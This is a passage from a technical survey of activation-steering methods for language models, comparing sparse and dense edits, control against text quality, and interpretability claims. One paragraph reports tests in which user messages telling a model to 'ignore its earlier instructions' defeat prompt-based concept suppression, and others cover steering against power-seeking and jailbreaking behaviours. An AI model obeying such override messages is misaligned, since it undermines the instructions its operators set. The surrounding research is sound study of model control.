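| English | 35.7%, 6.55 | 46.1%, 3.63 | 46.2%, 6.57 | 39.0%, 6.89 | 50.4%, 6.39 |
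| Spanish | 24.8%, 5.57 | 38.2%, 2.64 | 38.6%, 5.62 | 29.2%, 5.89 | 39.3%, 5.85 |
| Portuguese | 24.1%, 5.49 | 41.0%, 2.60 | 39.4%, 5.45 | 28.9%, 5.87 | 41.7%, 5.62 |
| Arabic | 19.3%, 3.00 | 20.0%, 2.10 | 22.7%, 2.93 | 22.5%, 3.10 | 25.0%, 3.27 |
| Hindi | 31.0%, 4.24 | 50.2%, 2.25 | 41.6%, 4.48 | 32.3%, 4.46 | 56.8%, 5.21 |

YaPO had the highest multiple-choice accuracy in every language, though its lead over the untrained methods was less than one point in Spanish and Portuguese. For open-ended answers, dense BiPO was best in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and YaPO was best in Arabic and Hindi. In English, YaPO's open-ended answers scored lower than the unedited model's. CAA raised multiple-choice accuracy in every language but made the open-ended answers much worse.

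YaPO's advantage disappeared on a larger model. On Gemma 2 9B, tested only in Arabic, BiPO had the best multiple-choice accuracy, at 26.5% compared with 25.6% for YaPO and 24.1% without an edit. SAS produced the best open-ended answers, rated 5.94 compared with 5.67 for YaPO and 5.60 for BiPO. But SAS used a strength tuned for this model, while BiPO and YaPO used a fixed strength.

On four general behaviours (hallucination, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and jailbreaking), plain CAA had the highest average score on Gemma 2 2B, at 1.90 on the scale from 1 to 4. YaPO scored 1.76, BiPO 1.68 and the unedited model 1.65. Jailbreaking hardly changed with any method, although BiPO had been very effective on that behaviour with Llama 2. On the multiple-choice questions, YaPO remained stable at strengths of 1.5 to 2, while CAA and SAS often collapsed above 0.5. MMLU accuracy stayed within about half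 a point of the original 57.6%.

### DSPA: features chosen for each prompt

A single vector has to suit every question, which is reasonable for one behaviour, such as power-seeking. But general preference data ranges from recipes to code, and what makes an answer better differs between them. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed et al., 2026) selects the features to edit separately for each prompt. It learns from preference pairs by counting and averaging, with no gradient descent on the edit.

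DSPA uses two autoencoders, one in an early layer to describe the prompt and one in a later layer to edit the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, these are layers 9 and 39 of 42. The method has two stages:

1. Before use, run the preference pairs through the model. For each late feature, subtract the share of tokens on which it is active in the rejected answer from its share in the preferred one. For each early feature, add up these differences over the prompts in which that feature is unusually frequent, and divide by the total number of pairs.
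2. For a new prompt, take the 32 early features active on the most tokens and add up their stored differences. Select the 16 late features with the lowest totals. Wherever one of these is active during the answer, reduce its strength by 0.2 times the strength of the strongest feature at that token, stopping at zero.

For example, suppose prompts about code have stored differences of −0.04 for filler phrases and −0.01 for personal statements, and prompts asking for advice have −0.01 and −0.05. With a budget of one feature, DSPA suppresses the filler feature in answers about code and the personal-statement feature in advice. If the strongest feature at a token has a strength of 50, DSPA subtracts 10, so a filler feature at 14 drops to 4 and one at 6 drops to 0. If the filler feature is inactive, the edit does nothing.

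DSPA is therefore sparse in features and usually in tokens. It is the only method in this section with a strict limit on how many features it changes.

Wedgwood and colleagues built the map from UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 prompts with preferred and rejected answers. They tested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a judge model rates from 1 to 10, and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. The table gives both scores.

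| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.91, 17.5% | 4.39, 21.1% | 4.12, 13.5% |
| Prompting | 3.84, 15.3% | 4.60, 22.5% | 3.88, 11.7% |
| Fixed set of features | 3.49, 9.3% | 4.33, 13.6% | 3.24, 8.6% |
| DSPA | 4.39, 19.3% | 5.02, 20.0% | 4.86, 17.8% |
| DPO | 4.36, 15.8% | 5.05, 17.4% | 5.52, 24.6% |

DSPA improved the MT-Bench score of all three models but slightly lowered Gemma 2 9B's AlpacaEval score. DPO was clearly better than DSPA on Qwen3 and might have done better on the Gemma models with more tuning, since Wedgwood and colleagues tried few settings for it. Editing the same features for every prompt lowered every score. This suggests that the choice of features should depend on the prompt, but the fixed edit also used a different strength, 0.5, which could have contributed to the drop.

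DSPA needs little data or computation. Using the same 250 preference pairs, Gemma 2 9B scored 4.82 on MT-Bench with DSPA and 4.10 with DPO. With the full data for Qwen3, building the map on one graphics processor took about one-fifteenth of the time that DPO took on four.

The edited features mostly concern style rather than content. A language model sorted the 50 late features that DSPA's map ranks highest for lowering. It classed 34 as managing the conversation, such as polite openings and filler phrases, and only 5 as concerning content. In a random sample of 50 features, 15 managed the conversation and 18 concerned content. Only one of the 50 top-ranked features related directly to safety. Nobody checked the labels systematically, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the difference is large.

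### FSRL: a trained adapter

A trained network can make this choice anew at every token. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) does this with Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), which edits layer 12 of Gemma 2 models. A single-layer adapter multiplies the activation x by a learned matrix W, adds a bias and soft-thresholds the result to get the edit v. The adapter learns a separate threshold for each feature and can strengthen a feature, weaken it or leave it unchanged. The program adds v to the features' strengths, sets negative results to zero and decodes the resulting list as in YaPO. Because v depends on x, the edit can change which features it affects, and by how much, at every token.

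Ferrao and colleagues train the adapter on UltraFeedback with a loss called SimPO and an L1 penalty on v. With their settings, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(10(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻) − 5) + λ‖v‖₁

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers. Unlike BiPO's loss, this one does not refer to the unedited model. If the averages are −1.0 and −1.2, the first term is 3.05, and the gap has to grow from 0.2 to more than 0.5 before the term falls below 0.69. Averages of −3 and −4 would bring it down to 0.007, even though both answers would be far less likely than before.

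The penalty applies to the adapter's output at each token, not to its weights. On average, the adapter changed 95 of about 65,000 features per token in the 2B model and 58 of about 16,000 in the 9B model. The adapter itself is large, with about 151 million entries in W alone for the 2B model. It edited a few features far more often than the rest, but it also edited many others rarely, so it changes many more features over a whole text than at one token.

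Ferrao and colleagues compared several ways of making the edit sparse, using an earlier design and a different autoencoder. Soft-thresholding changed 360 features per token and reached a loss of 2.60. A version that could only strengthen features changed 930 per token and reached 2.71. Keeping a fixed share of the largest outputs reached 2.69 at best, while changing nearly three times as many features as soft-thresholding. They also tried penalising the number of edited features directly. This required a learning rate about 1,000 times higher for the thresholds than for the other weights, and the results were no better.

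Fixed vectors did much worse on this loss than the final adapter. On the 2B model, a mean difference reduced it from 6.99 to 5.64 in activation space and to 5.39 in feature space, compared with 2.58 for the final adapter. Both vectors were averages, so the comparison does not show how well a trained fixed vector such as YaPO's would do.

To find out what the adapter had learned, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features by their descriptions. "Style" covered punctuation, lists, headings, length and tone, while "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety. They then switched off the adapter's edits to one group at a time. In the 2B model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the style edits but only to 2.63 without the alignment edits. In the 9B model, it rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style edits and to 2.67 without the alignment edits. Removing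 the style edits undid more than half of the adapter's improvement in the 2B model but only about a fifth in the 9B model. The language model's sorting agreed only moderately with a human's for three of the four combinations of model and group, but removing the style edits still did more harm than removing the alignment edits when the researchers allowed for features wrongly included in each group.

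DSPA's features support the same conclusion, since they also came from UltraFeedback and few concerned content. But they mostly involved conversational phrases, and few involved lists or other formatting. The preferences in the data seem to depend on style in general, and each method picks up a different part of it.

The low loss did not produce good answers. The table includes adapters retrained without access to style features. The Maths column shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the last column shows the win rate on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval.

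| Model | Version | Loss | Maths | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | no edit | 6.99 | 53.5% | 8.5% |
| | adapter | 2.58 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| | adapter without style features | 3.90 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | no edit | 6.09 | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| | adapter | 2.46 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| | adapter without style features | 2.62 | 18.6% | 5.6% |

Some of the edited 2B model's text had no spaces between words. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushes style features to extreme values, because SimPO has no term that keeps the edited model close to the original. But the loss cannot be the whole explanation, because a 9B model with all its weights fine-tuned with SimPO scored 77.8% on the maths problems, slightly better than the original. The fine-tuned 2B model's score dropped to 4.4%.

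Changing fewer features did not preserve the 2B model's maths performance either. At nearly the same preference loss, the model solved 44.1% of the maths problems with the earlier adapter, which edited 360 features per token, but 7.1% with the final one, which edited 95. The drop may not be due to sparsity, because the two adapters used different autoencoders and only the final one prevented negative feature strengths. Still, the number of edited features doesn't measure how much each one changes, and the preference loss did not reflect the drop in maths performance.

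## Control strength against quality of text

As FSRL showed, an edit that changes few features can still ruin the text. A useful comparison measures how much an edit damages the text for a given amount of control. Control and damage both usually grow with the strength of the edit, so a fair test has to vary the strength.

### Why strong edits damage text

A model's later layers are trained only on activations that its earlier layers produce. A strong edit creates activations outside that range, which the later layers were not trained to handle. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that even a plain shift can produce such activations.

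Normalisation layers add to the problem because they rescale every activation to a standard size. If an activation has length 10 and the edit adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the total length is 11.2, so the original content keeps 89% of its weight after rescaling. That share falls to 32% if the added vector has length 30, and to 10% if it has length 100. At that point the later layers receive little information about the prompt, and the model tends to repeat itself or write about the added concept regardless of the question.

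The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas edited layer 17 of a model and measured how far the activations in each later layer moved, relative to their normal length. An edit to the residual stream moved them 10 to 100 times as far as an edit to the attention queries, and the effect persisted through the later layers. A changed query only alters the weights with which a head averages existing vectors, so the head's output stays within the range of those vectors, while a vector added to the residual stream has no such limit. The two edits had the same nominal strength, but that doesn't guarantee the same effect on the text. However, in a second test that varied the strength, query edits reached task success similar to that of residual stream edits with a smaller change in the next-token probabilities.

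Damage from an edit builds up over the text because the model generates each token from the ones before it. If an edit gives each token a 1% chance of introducing an error that the text doesn't recover from, 18% of continuations will contain such an error after 20 tokens and 72% after 128. A test of only the next token would hardly detect the problem.

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) try to limit the damage to text quality by adding three corrections to every steering method they test. They restore the activation's original length after the edit, cap extreme values, and penalise repeated tokens when the model picks the next word.

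### The strength curve

At low strength, an edit has little visible effect. As the strength rises, the wanted behaviour appears more often, but the answers become less relevant and eventually incoherent. Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off on AxBench with 14 strengths per concept. For every method, the rating for following the instruction fell steadily as the strength rose. The rating for expressing the concept rose and then fell when they edited earlier layers, presumably because incoherent text no longer expresses the concept. When they edited later layers, it mostly kept rising.

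Because the AxBench score combines three ratings, it usually peaks somewhere in the middle. A single answer might receive these ratings:

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| high | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| very high | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best strength differs between methods and concepts, so using the same strength for two methods does not ensure a fair comparison. Choosing each method's best strength on the test prompts would also be unfair, because it rewards lucky results. AxBench avoids this by choosing the strength on separate instructions.

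### Comparing methods at equal quality

The toxicity comparison in *LinEAS* used one strength for each method. Rodríguez and colleagues ran CAA and Lin-AcT at their default strength of 1, and ITI at 0.5 after a simple search. CAA applied to all layers of DeepSeek-7B cut toxicity to 0.07%, but perplexity passed 1,000. When they applied CAA to the middle layer only, perplexity stayed at 8.7, but toxicity was 4.7%, slightly higher than without an edit. Neither setting reduced toxicity while keeping perplexity low, so these results don't show what CAA can do at a suitable strength.

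*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* fills this gap by varying the strength of each method from 0 to 10 and reporting full curves of toxicity against quality. It also reports the lowest toxicity each method reached on the TET prompts when perplexity on Wikipedia could rise by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3%. Within these limits, CAA had lower toxicity than LinEAS on two of the three models, with 4.5% against 6.5% on Gemma 2 2B and 14.2% against 15.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B. LinEAS had lower toxicity on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with 9.8% against 13.7%.

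The choice of layers and strength therefore caused CAA's collapse, so the collapse is not evidence that mean differences are useless. The new comparison is also biased, but against LinEAS, because all methods edited the attention outputs, where LinEAS had already done poorly on Gemma, and LinEAS trained for 150 steps instead of 1,000.

Requiring a minimum text quality can also distort a comparison. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored AxBench results with a minimum for the judge's fluency and instruction ratings. Once the minimum passed 1.2 out of 2, the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most. Because each method fails the minimum on different concepts, the comparison kept only concepts that passed for every method and model. Raising the minimum from 1.4 to 1.5 appeared to increase Lin-AcT's average improvement from 128% to 138%, but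 only because it removed concepts on which Lin-AcT did badly. Reporting the full curve of control strength against text quality avoids having to pick a minimum.

### Measures that miss broken text

The Wikipedia test helped to expose CAA's collapse, but it is much less informative about small changes. In the *LinEAS* comparison, ITI lowered perplexity below that of the unedited model in all four cases, for example from 10.7 to 9.6 on Qwen-7B and from 8.5 to 7.7 on DeepSeek-7B, while MMLU accuracy barely changed. The edit against toxicity plausibly shifted predictions towards neutral prose, which suits an encyclopedia. It is unlikely to have improved the four models' writing overall.

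A more direct way to measure text quality is to use a second model to compute the perplexity of the edited model's own output. Eshraghi and colleagues use GPT-2 as the second model. Repetitive text can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so they also measure how often sequences of three or four tokens recur. Prompts written to provoke toxicity cause another problem, because even a sensible continuation of a strange prompt can have high perplexity.

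For this reason, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, had a language model rate fluency as 0, 1 or 2. They used sparse autoencoders to make GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B less toxic. To find the relevant features, they ran a list of profane and insulting words through each autoencoder, took the features that were active most often or most strongly, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand, which left three to eight per layer. They then multiplied a feature's decoder direction by the feature's highest recorded value and by a strength between 0.5 and 2.5, and subtracted the result from the activation.

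They compared three rules for when to apply the edit:

- The constant edit subtracts one feature's direction at every token.
- The per-input edit acts on the whole text if any token in it activates a toxic feature.
- The per-token edit acts only on the tokens that activate a toxic feature.

On GPT-2, the constant edit at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths 2 and 2.5, lower than fine-tuning with DPO did. But at strengths of 1.5 and above, the judge found almost all of the text incoherent. The edit failed in the same way as CAA, although it used a single feature. The two conditional edits kept more of the text at least partly fluent but reduced toxicity less.

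Accuracy on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed, even at strength 2.5. The largest drop was about 6%, for GPT-2 on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the edit preserves the model's knowledge and mainly disturbs its choice of words. That may be right, but the benchmarks are a weak test. They are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, so the model does not have to write anything. GPT-2 Small also does little better than guessing on several of them, so its accuracy on those could not fall much.

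Gemma did much better. At strength 2.5, the constant edit lowered its average toxicity score to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fluency stayed about the same. The only notable exception was the per-input edit at layer 20, which produced more incoherent text at that strength. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma's size or its different type of autoencoder may explain this. The strengths may also not be equivalent across models, because a feature's highest value can be much larger relative to the activation in one model than in another. Each continuation had only 20 tokens, so damage that builds up slowly would not appear.

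Setting the toxic features to zero did little harm to fluency, but it reduced toxicity less than subtracting a large multiple of their directions did. It lowered the toxicity score by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma.

Steering worked slightly less well with a larger autoencoder. Gemma's toxicity score after steering was on average 0.062 higher with 65,000 features than with 16,000, because the larger autoencoder had split toxicity into narrower features that were less effective to edit alone. Subtracting the sum of all the toxic directions reduced the gap to 0.01.

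### Editing some of the tokens

Steering usually acts at every token. Eshraghi and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by flipping a coin. They build one steering vector v from the decoder directions of the features that differ most between texts with and without the behaviour. At token t, the edit adds

mₜ · α · v

where α is the strength and mₜ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A variant flips one coin for the whole text and, if it comes up heads, edits only a window of 32 or 64 tokens at the start of the prompt.

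On Llama 3.1 8B, editing half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. In making text express fear or sadness, editing 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. The single-coin variant was weaker. With p at 0.5 and a window of 32 tokens, it produced about half as much fear as independent coin flips. In toxicity tests on Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose steadily with the share of edited tokens.

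Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that most of the edits in ordinary steering are redundant, but the edits may instead have been stronger than necessary. They set α with every token edited and kept it fixed when they lowered p, so halving the share of edited tokens also halved the average edit across all tokens. If full steering was already past the point where more strength reduces toxicity, editing every token at half the strength might have worked just as well. The emotion results fit this explanation, since 70% of the edits gave not much more than 70% of the effect.

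In a separate test on fear, they looked for the best strength at each p while keeping the text fluent. The best strength rose as the share of edited tokens fell. This suggests that the total amount of editing matters, so fewer edits have to be larger. Adding a vector of length 4 at half of the tokens gives the same average length, 2, as adding one of length 2 at every token. But the average squared length is 8 instead of 4, so if large changes do disproportionate harm, skipping tokens at random could make the text worse.

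Choosing the tokens deliberately should work better than choosing them at random. DSAS, the method in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, learns a gate for each layer and applies it to an existing edit T. It replaces an activation a with

(1 − h) · a + h · T(a), where h = σ(θ · a + b)

The gate h is a logistic classifier's estimate of how toxic the current activation is. If the full edit would add 5 to a neuron and h is 0.1, DSAS adds 0.5. The classifier is trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Because the labels apply to whole sentences rather than individual words, training uses the average activation of each sentence, reduced to the five main directions of variation to limit overfitting. If the classifier cannot separate the two groups, h stays near 0.5 and DSAS acts like ordinary steering at half strength.

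The table shows toxicity on the TET prompts within the quality budget described above, first for each method alone and then with DSAS.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7%, 8.6% | 4.5%, 3.5% | 14.2%, 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5%, 11.8% | 7.0%, 3.2% | 18.8%, 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8%, 4.0% | 6.5%, 2.3% | 15.6%, 12.8% |

DSAS improved every combination. Training the gate together with LinEAS lowered Gemma's toxicity further, to 0.9% with the logistic gate and 1.6% with a gate that outputs zero for negative values. Only the second gate is strictly sparse in tokens, because the logistic function never reaches zero. On the two Qwen models, joint training was no better than adding DSAS afterwards.

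These results are strong evidence that DSAS protects harmless text, but they provide little evidence about the quality of text where the gate opens. Both quality measures use harmless material (Wikipedia sentences and exam questions), on which the gate should be nearly closed. DSAS can therefore apply a much stronger edit on toxic prompts without exceeding the budget, even if this makes the resulting text worse.

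One experiment used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. After a neutral opening about an old man with two sons, the model switched to computer code under CAA alone but continued the story under CAA with DSAS, even at twice the strength. After an opening about a monkey that loves bananas, the model under CAA with DSAS avoided bananas but wrote nonsense about living in a file.

### Better edits or smaller edits

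The token experiments raise the question of whether sparse edits in general preserve quality because they leave the right activations unchanged or just because they are smaller. The *LinEAS* sparsity experiment could not separate these explanations, because its penalty removes some parts of an edit and also shrinks the rest.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas trained one autoencoder with an L1 penalty on its features and an otherwise identical one with an L2 penalty, which shrinks features without making them zero. They compared the two on the maze task with the same three models, where gradient steps move the features towards the prototype of a short, safe or long path. They measured side effects by drift, the change in distance to the other two prototypes.

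L1 caused less drift than L2 for all models and targets, and with the stronger of two penalty weights, L2 caused up to 4.9 times as much as L1. A weaker effect does not explain L1's lower drift, because both autoencoders brought the features about equally close to the target prototype.

However, the test measures positions in feature space, not text. Each autoencoder has its own features and prototypes, so the same amount of drift may correspond to different changes in the model. Lower drift may also make little practical difference, since using an autoencoder at all barely raised the success rate in the mazes.

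Another of their experiments shows that an edit that uses no sparse features can cause very little distortion. On TruthfulQA, they compared fixed vectors with gradient steps that can change every number in an ordinary query. The table shows the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, then the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the edit.

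| Method | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 67.5%, 0 | 73.7%, 0 |
| ITI | 67.8%, 0.010 | 74.2%, 0.033 |
| CAA | 69.1%, 0.107 | 75.7%, 0.064 |
| Fixed vector on queries | 70.8%, 0.031 | 78.7%, 0.082 |
| Gradient steps on queries | 74.1%, 0.002 | 79.3%, 0.001 |

The gradient steps had the best score and by far the lowest distortion on both models, probably because they compute a separate edit for each input and stop once the result is close enough to the target. A fixed vector makes the same change even where none is needed. Adapting the size of the edit to the input may therefore matter more than keeping the edit sparse.

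A simple calculation shows that a dense edit can do less damage than a sparse one if we know exactly how much each neuron contributes to the wanted effect. Suppose an edit can change 1,000 neurons. Raising any of 100 useful neurons by one unit adds 1 to the effect, and raising any of the other 900 adds 0.1. Suppose also that damage equals the sum of the squared changes. The least damaging edit then changes each neuron in proportion to its usefulness. For an effect of size E, its damage is E²/(100 × 1² + 900 × 0.1²) = E²/109. An edit restricted to the 100 useful neurons does damage of E²/100, which is 9% more.

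Training on a few examples gives only estimates. If each is typically off by 0.3, the errors in the 900 weak neurons add a lot of damage but almost no effect. With these errors, the sparse edit does about 35% less damage than the dense one for the same effect, if it selects the right neurons. Sparsity can also help if changing some neurons does more harm than changing others, which this calculation leaves out.

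Finding out which of these applies in a real model would require training a dense edit and a sparse edit with the same loss, data and layers, then measuring control and text quality across the full range of strengths for each. Comparing the edits at equal effect would show which does less damage, and comparing them at equal size, such as the same total squared change over all layers and tokens, would show whether selection adds anything beyond shrinkage. The experiment would also need a dense edit trained with a squared penalty, which shrinks without selecting, and an edit trained on randomly chosen neurons. None of the experiments above includes all of these comparisons, so the claim that sparsity itself preserves quality remains unproven.

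### Prompting and fine-tuning

Editing activations is of limited use if prompting works better. In the *LinEAS* comparison, prompting did poorly at reducing toxicity. An instruction to continue the text in a non-toxic way lowered Qwen-7B's toxicity rate on TET from 25.2% to 21.2% but raised it on RealToxicityPrompts from 3.9% to 6.8%. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter greatly reduced toxicity, with almost no change in perplexity and a drop of only 0.2 points in MMLU accuracy. However, the adapter had the advantage of being trained using the classifier that scored the results.

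AxBench tests the broader skill of bringing a given concept into answers to unrelated instructions. Its concepts come from the labels of autoencoder features. A separate language model wrote the training responses that contain each concept, and the model to be steered wrote the ordinary responses. The edited model answers ten instructions in up to 128 tokens. The prompting baseline uses a prompt that another language model wrote for the concept.

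The original results, from January 2025, are averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting scored 0.894, LoReFT 0.741 and LoRA 0.615. The best steering vector, from a new method called ReFT-r1, scored 0.543, compared with 0.239 for mean differences and 0.165 for autoencoder features. The lowest score above zero is 1, so at least 76% of the answers steered with mean differences and at least 83% of those steered with features scored zero.

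ReFT-r1 trains one vector w both to detect the concept and to produce it. At each token, the detection value is the dot product of the activation with w, or zero if that is negative. During training, the method averages the k largest values in the text and adds w times this average to every activation. The loss is the cross-entropy of a response that contains the concept, plus an L1 penalty on all detection values outside the top k. If the values are 4, 2, 1 and 0 and k is 2, the edit adds 3w and the penalty applies to the 1. The penalty pushes the detection values toward zero on all but a few tokens, but w itself is dense. At test time, the edit is an ordinary steering vector with an adjustable strength. At any given instruction rating, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating of the steering methods.

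Later methods narrowed the gap to prompting. The table shows scores for concepts from layer 20 of each model. HyperSteer's scores are for concepts in its training data.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
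| Learned vector, original AxBench | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Learned vector, RePS experiments | 0.568 | 0.788 |
| BiPO vector | 0.173 | 0.217 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |

The two rows for learned vectors show how much the scores depend on training details. Both vectors are trained to reproduce responses that contain the concept. In the RePS experiments, however, Wu and colleagues drew a random strength at each training step, which made training more stable, and searched widely for good settings. The near-zero scores in the original benchmark were therefore due to its training set-up rather than to a weakness of learned vectors in general.

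RePS adds a preference loss. For a response c that contains the concept and an ordinary response y, it computes

Δ⁺ = (β / length of c) · log p(c) − (1 / length of y) · log p(y)

with the edit switched on, and minimises −log σ(Δ⁺). The weight β is log p(y) − log p(c) in the unedited model, or 1 if that is smaller. If the unedited model gives the ordinary response a log-probability of −50 and the other −80, then β is 30, so the loss puts most weight on making the unlikely response likely. A second term does the reverse, rewarding the ordinary response after the program removes the part of the activation that points along the vector. Unlike BiPO, RePS does not measure progress relative to the unedited model. Wu and colleagues suspect that this reference holds BiPO back when the wanted text is very unusual.

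Prompting still scored higher on larger models. On Gemma 3 27B it scored 1.547, compared with 1.269 for the RePS vector. It was also better at keeping a concept out of the text, except when users tried to override it. When the user's message told Gemma 3 12B to ignore its earlier instructions, the suppression score was 0.870 with the RePS vector and 0.427 with an instruction placed before the message. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.734 and 0.275. Such messages work less well against the vector because they cannot switch off an edit to the activations.

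In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate steering vectors. It takes a description of the concept and the main model's activations on the prompt, and outputs one vector for that combination. After training on about 16,000 descriptions, it slightly outscored prompting on concepts from the training set. On new concepts it scored 0.608 for the 2B model and 0.934 for the 9B model, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. Without access to the user's prompt, it scored only 0.373 and 0.633 on new concepts, which is further evidence that one fixed vector per concept is too inflexible. The second network starts as a copy of the main model with some layers removed, so it takes far more compute to train and run than a single vector.

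In May 2026, a method that imitates the effect of prompting on activations set new records on both layer-20 sets, ahead of prompting and LoRA. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) attributes the method's lead over prompting to higher concept ratings. On the 2B model, the answers were also noticeably less relevant, so part of the gain reflects a different balance between control and quality. In the same experiments, combining steering with prompting made models follow instructions more accurately than prompting alone, but it made some models' text less coherent.

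AxBench has several limits as a test of control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that the benchmark's concepts are often very narrow and that its instructions are sampled at random rather than designed to test particular concepts. Yang and colleagues add that it checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following, so it can miss lost knowledge or weakened safety training. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair to steering, because the models were trained to follow instructions.

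Results on the benchmark also give little support for sparse edits so far. ReFT-r1, RePS and HyperSteer all produce dense vectors. DSI's 64-neuron edits matched the benchmark's dense baselines but scored lower than its edits to more neurons.

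## Whether the selected parts explain the behaviour

A sparse edit may still be useful even if it preserves quality no better than a dense one, because it identifies a small set of parts that researchers can study. Some researchers also treat this set as an explanation of the behaviour. They reason that if training picked a few neurons or heads, and editing only those changes the behaviour, the model must produce the behaviour there. Doan and colleagues, for example, write that their learned masks reveal which neurons "causally mediate" behaviours.

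Experiments often support the first two steps, but the conclusion also requires that the model uses these parts when nobody is editing its activations, and that training could not equally well have picked a very different set.

### Steering and normal operation

Suppose the score of a polite answer is a + 2b, where a and b are the values of two neurons. On ordinary text, a varies between 0 and 3 while b stays at 0, so the unedited model's politeness depends entirely on a. Raising b by 1 adds 2 to the score, while raising a by 1 adds only 1. Training with a penalty on the size of the edit would therefore select b, a neuron that plays no part in the model's usual politeness.

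Experiments on steered models do not settle how a model produces the same behaviour without steering. Cheng and colleagues traced how a refusal vector affects the later layers of three models. About 10% of the connections between components were enough to pass on 85% of the vector's effect, and the remaining connections passed on almost none. This is strong evidence about how the vector works but weaker evidence about how the models refuse unaided, because each measurement compares a steered run with an unsteered run on the same text.

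Even a neuron that the model uses may serve several concepts because of superposition, so selecting it for one concept doesn't show that it represents that concept.

### Two neurons with the same effect

Suppose neurons A and B affect the later layers in the same way, so only the sum of their shifts matters, and their shifts must total 2. If A gets s and B gets 2 − s, the L1 penalty is |s| + |2 − s|, which equals 2 for every s from 0 to 2.

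| Shifts to A and B | Total shift | L1 penalty | Squared penalty | Neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all of these edits, so the result depends on where training starts. Both shifts have the same slope and the same soft threshold, so the gap between them stays constant as long as both are positive. Shifts that start equal therefore end equal, and if A starts 0.6 ahead, it ends 0.6 ahead. A penalty on the number of changed neurons would favour changing only one, but it could be either. Only the squared penalty has a single best solution, an even split, and it does not produce zeros.

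Real neurons are rarely identical, but small differences make the choice look more meaningful than it is. If A is 1% more effective than B, the L1 penalty favours putting the whole shift on A. A different sample of 32 training sentences could make B look slightly better, and the edit would then move entirely to B.

LinEAS is partly protected from this problem because its loss has a separate term for every neuron. If neurons A and B both differ between toxic and harmless text and only A is edited, the loss still includes B's mismatch. Methods whose loss depends only on the model's output, such as LoFiT and BiPO, have no such terms.

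The same ambiguity affects whole steering vectors. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), infinitely many different directions at one layer can have equivalent effects on behaviour, because many changes to an activation barely affect the output. Adding any of these changes to a working vector gives another working vector. The paper concludes that equivalent behaviour cannot support claims about a model's internal representations without further constraints. Sparsity is one such constraint, but it can still leave several answers, as with the two identical neurons.

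### CAS-BiPO's causal argument

Doan and colleagues support their interpretation with a formula from causal inference. They describe the model as a chain X → H → Y, where X is the prompt, H is the residual stream at one layer and Y is the output. For an edit δ, their formula is

P(Y | do(H = h + δ)) = Σ_h′ P(Y | H = h + δ, X = x) · P(H = h′ | X = x)

where "do" means that someone sets H to this value instead of just observing it. They call this a front-door formula, after a method for estimating a cause's effect through an intermediate variable when the cause and the outcome may share a hidden influence.

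The first factor on the right does not contain h′, and the second sums to 1 over all values of h′, so the formula reduces to P(Y | H = h + δ, X = x). These are the output probabilities from running the later layers on the edited activation, and any steering experiment can compute them directly.

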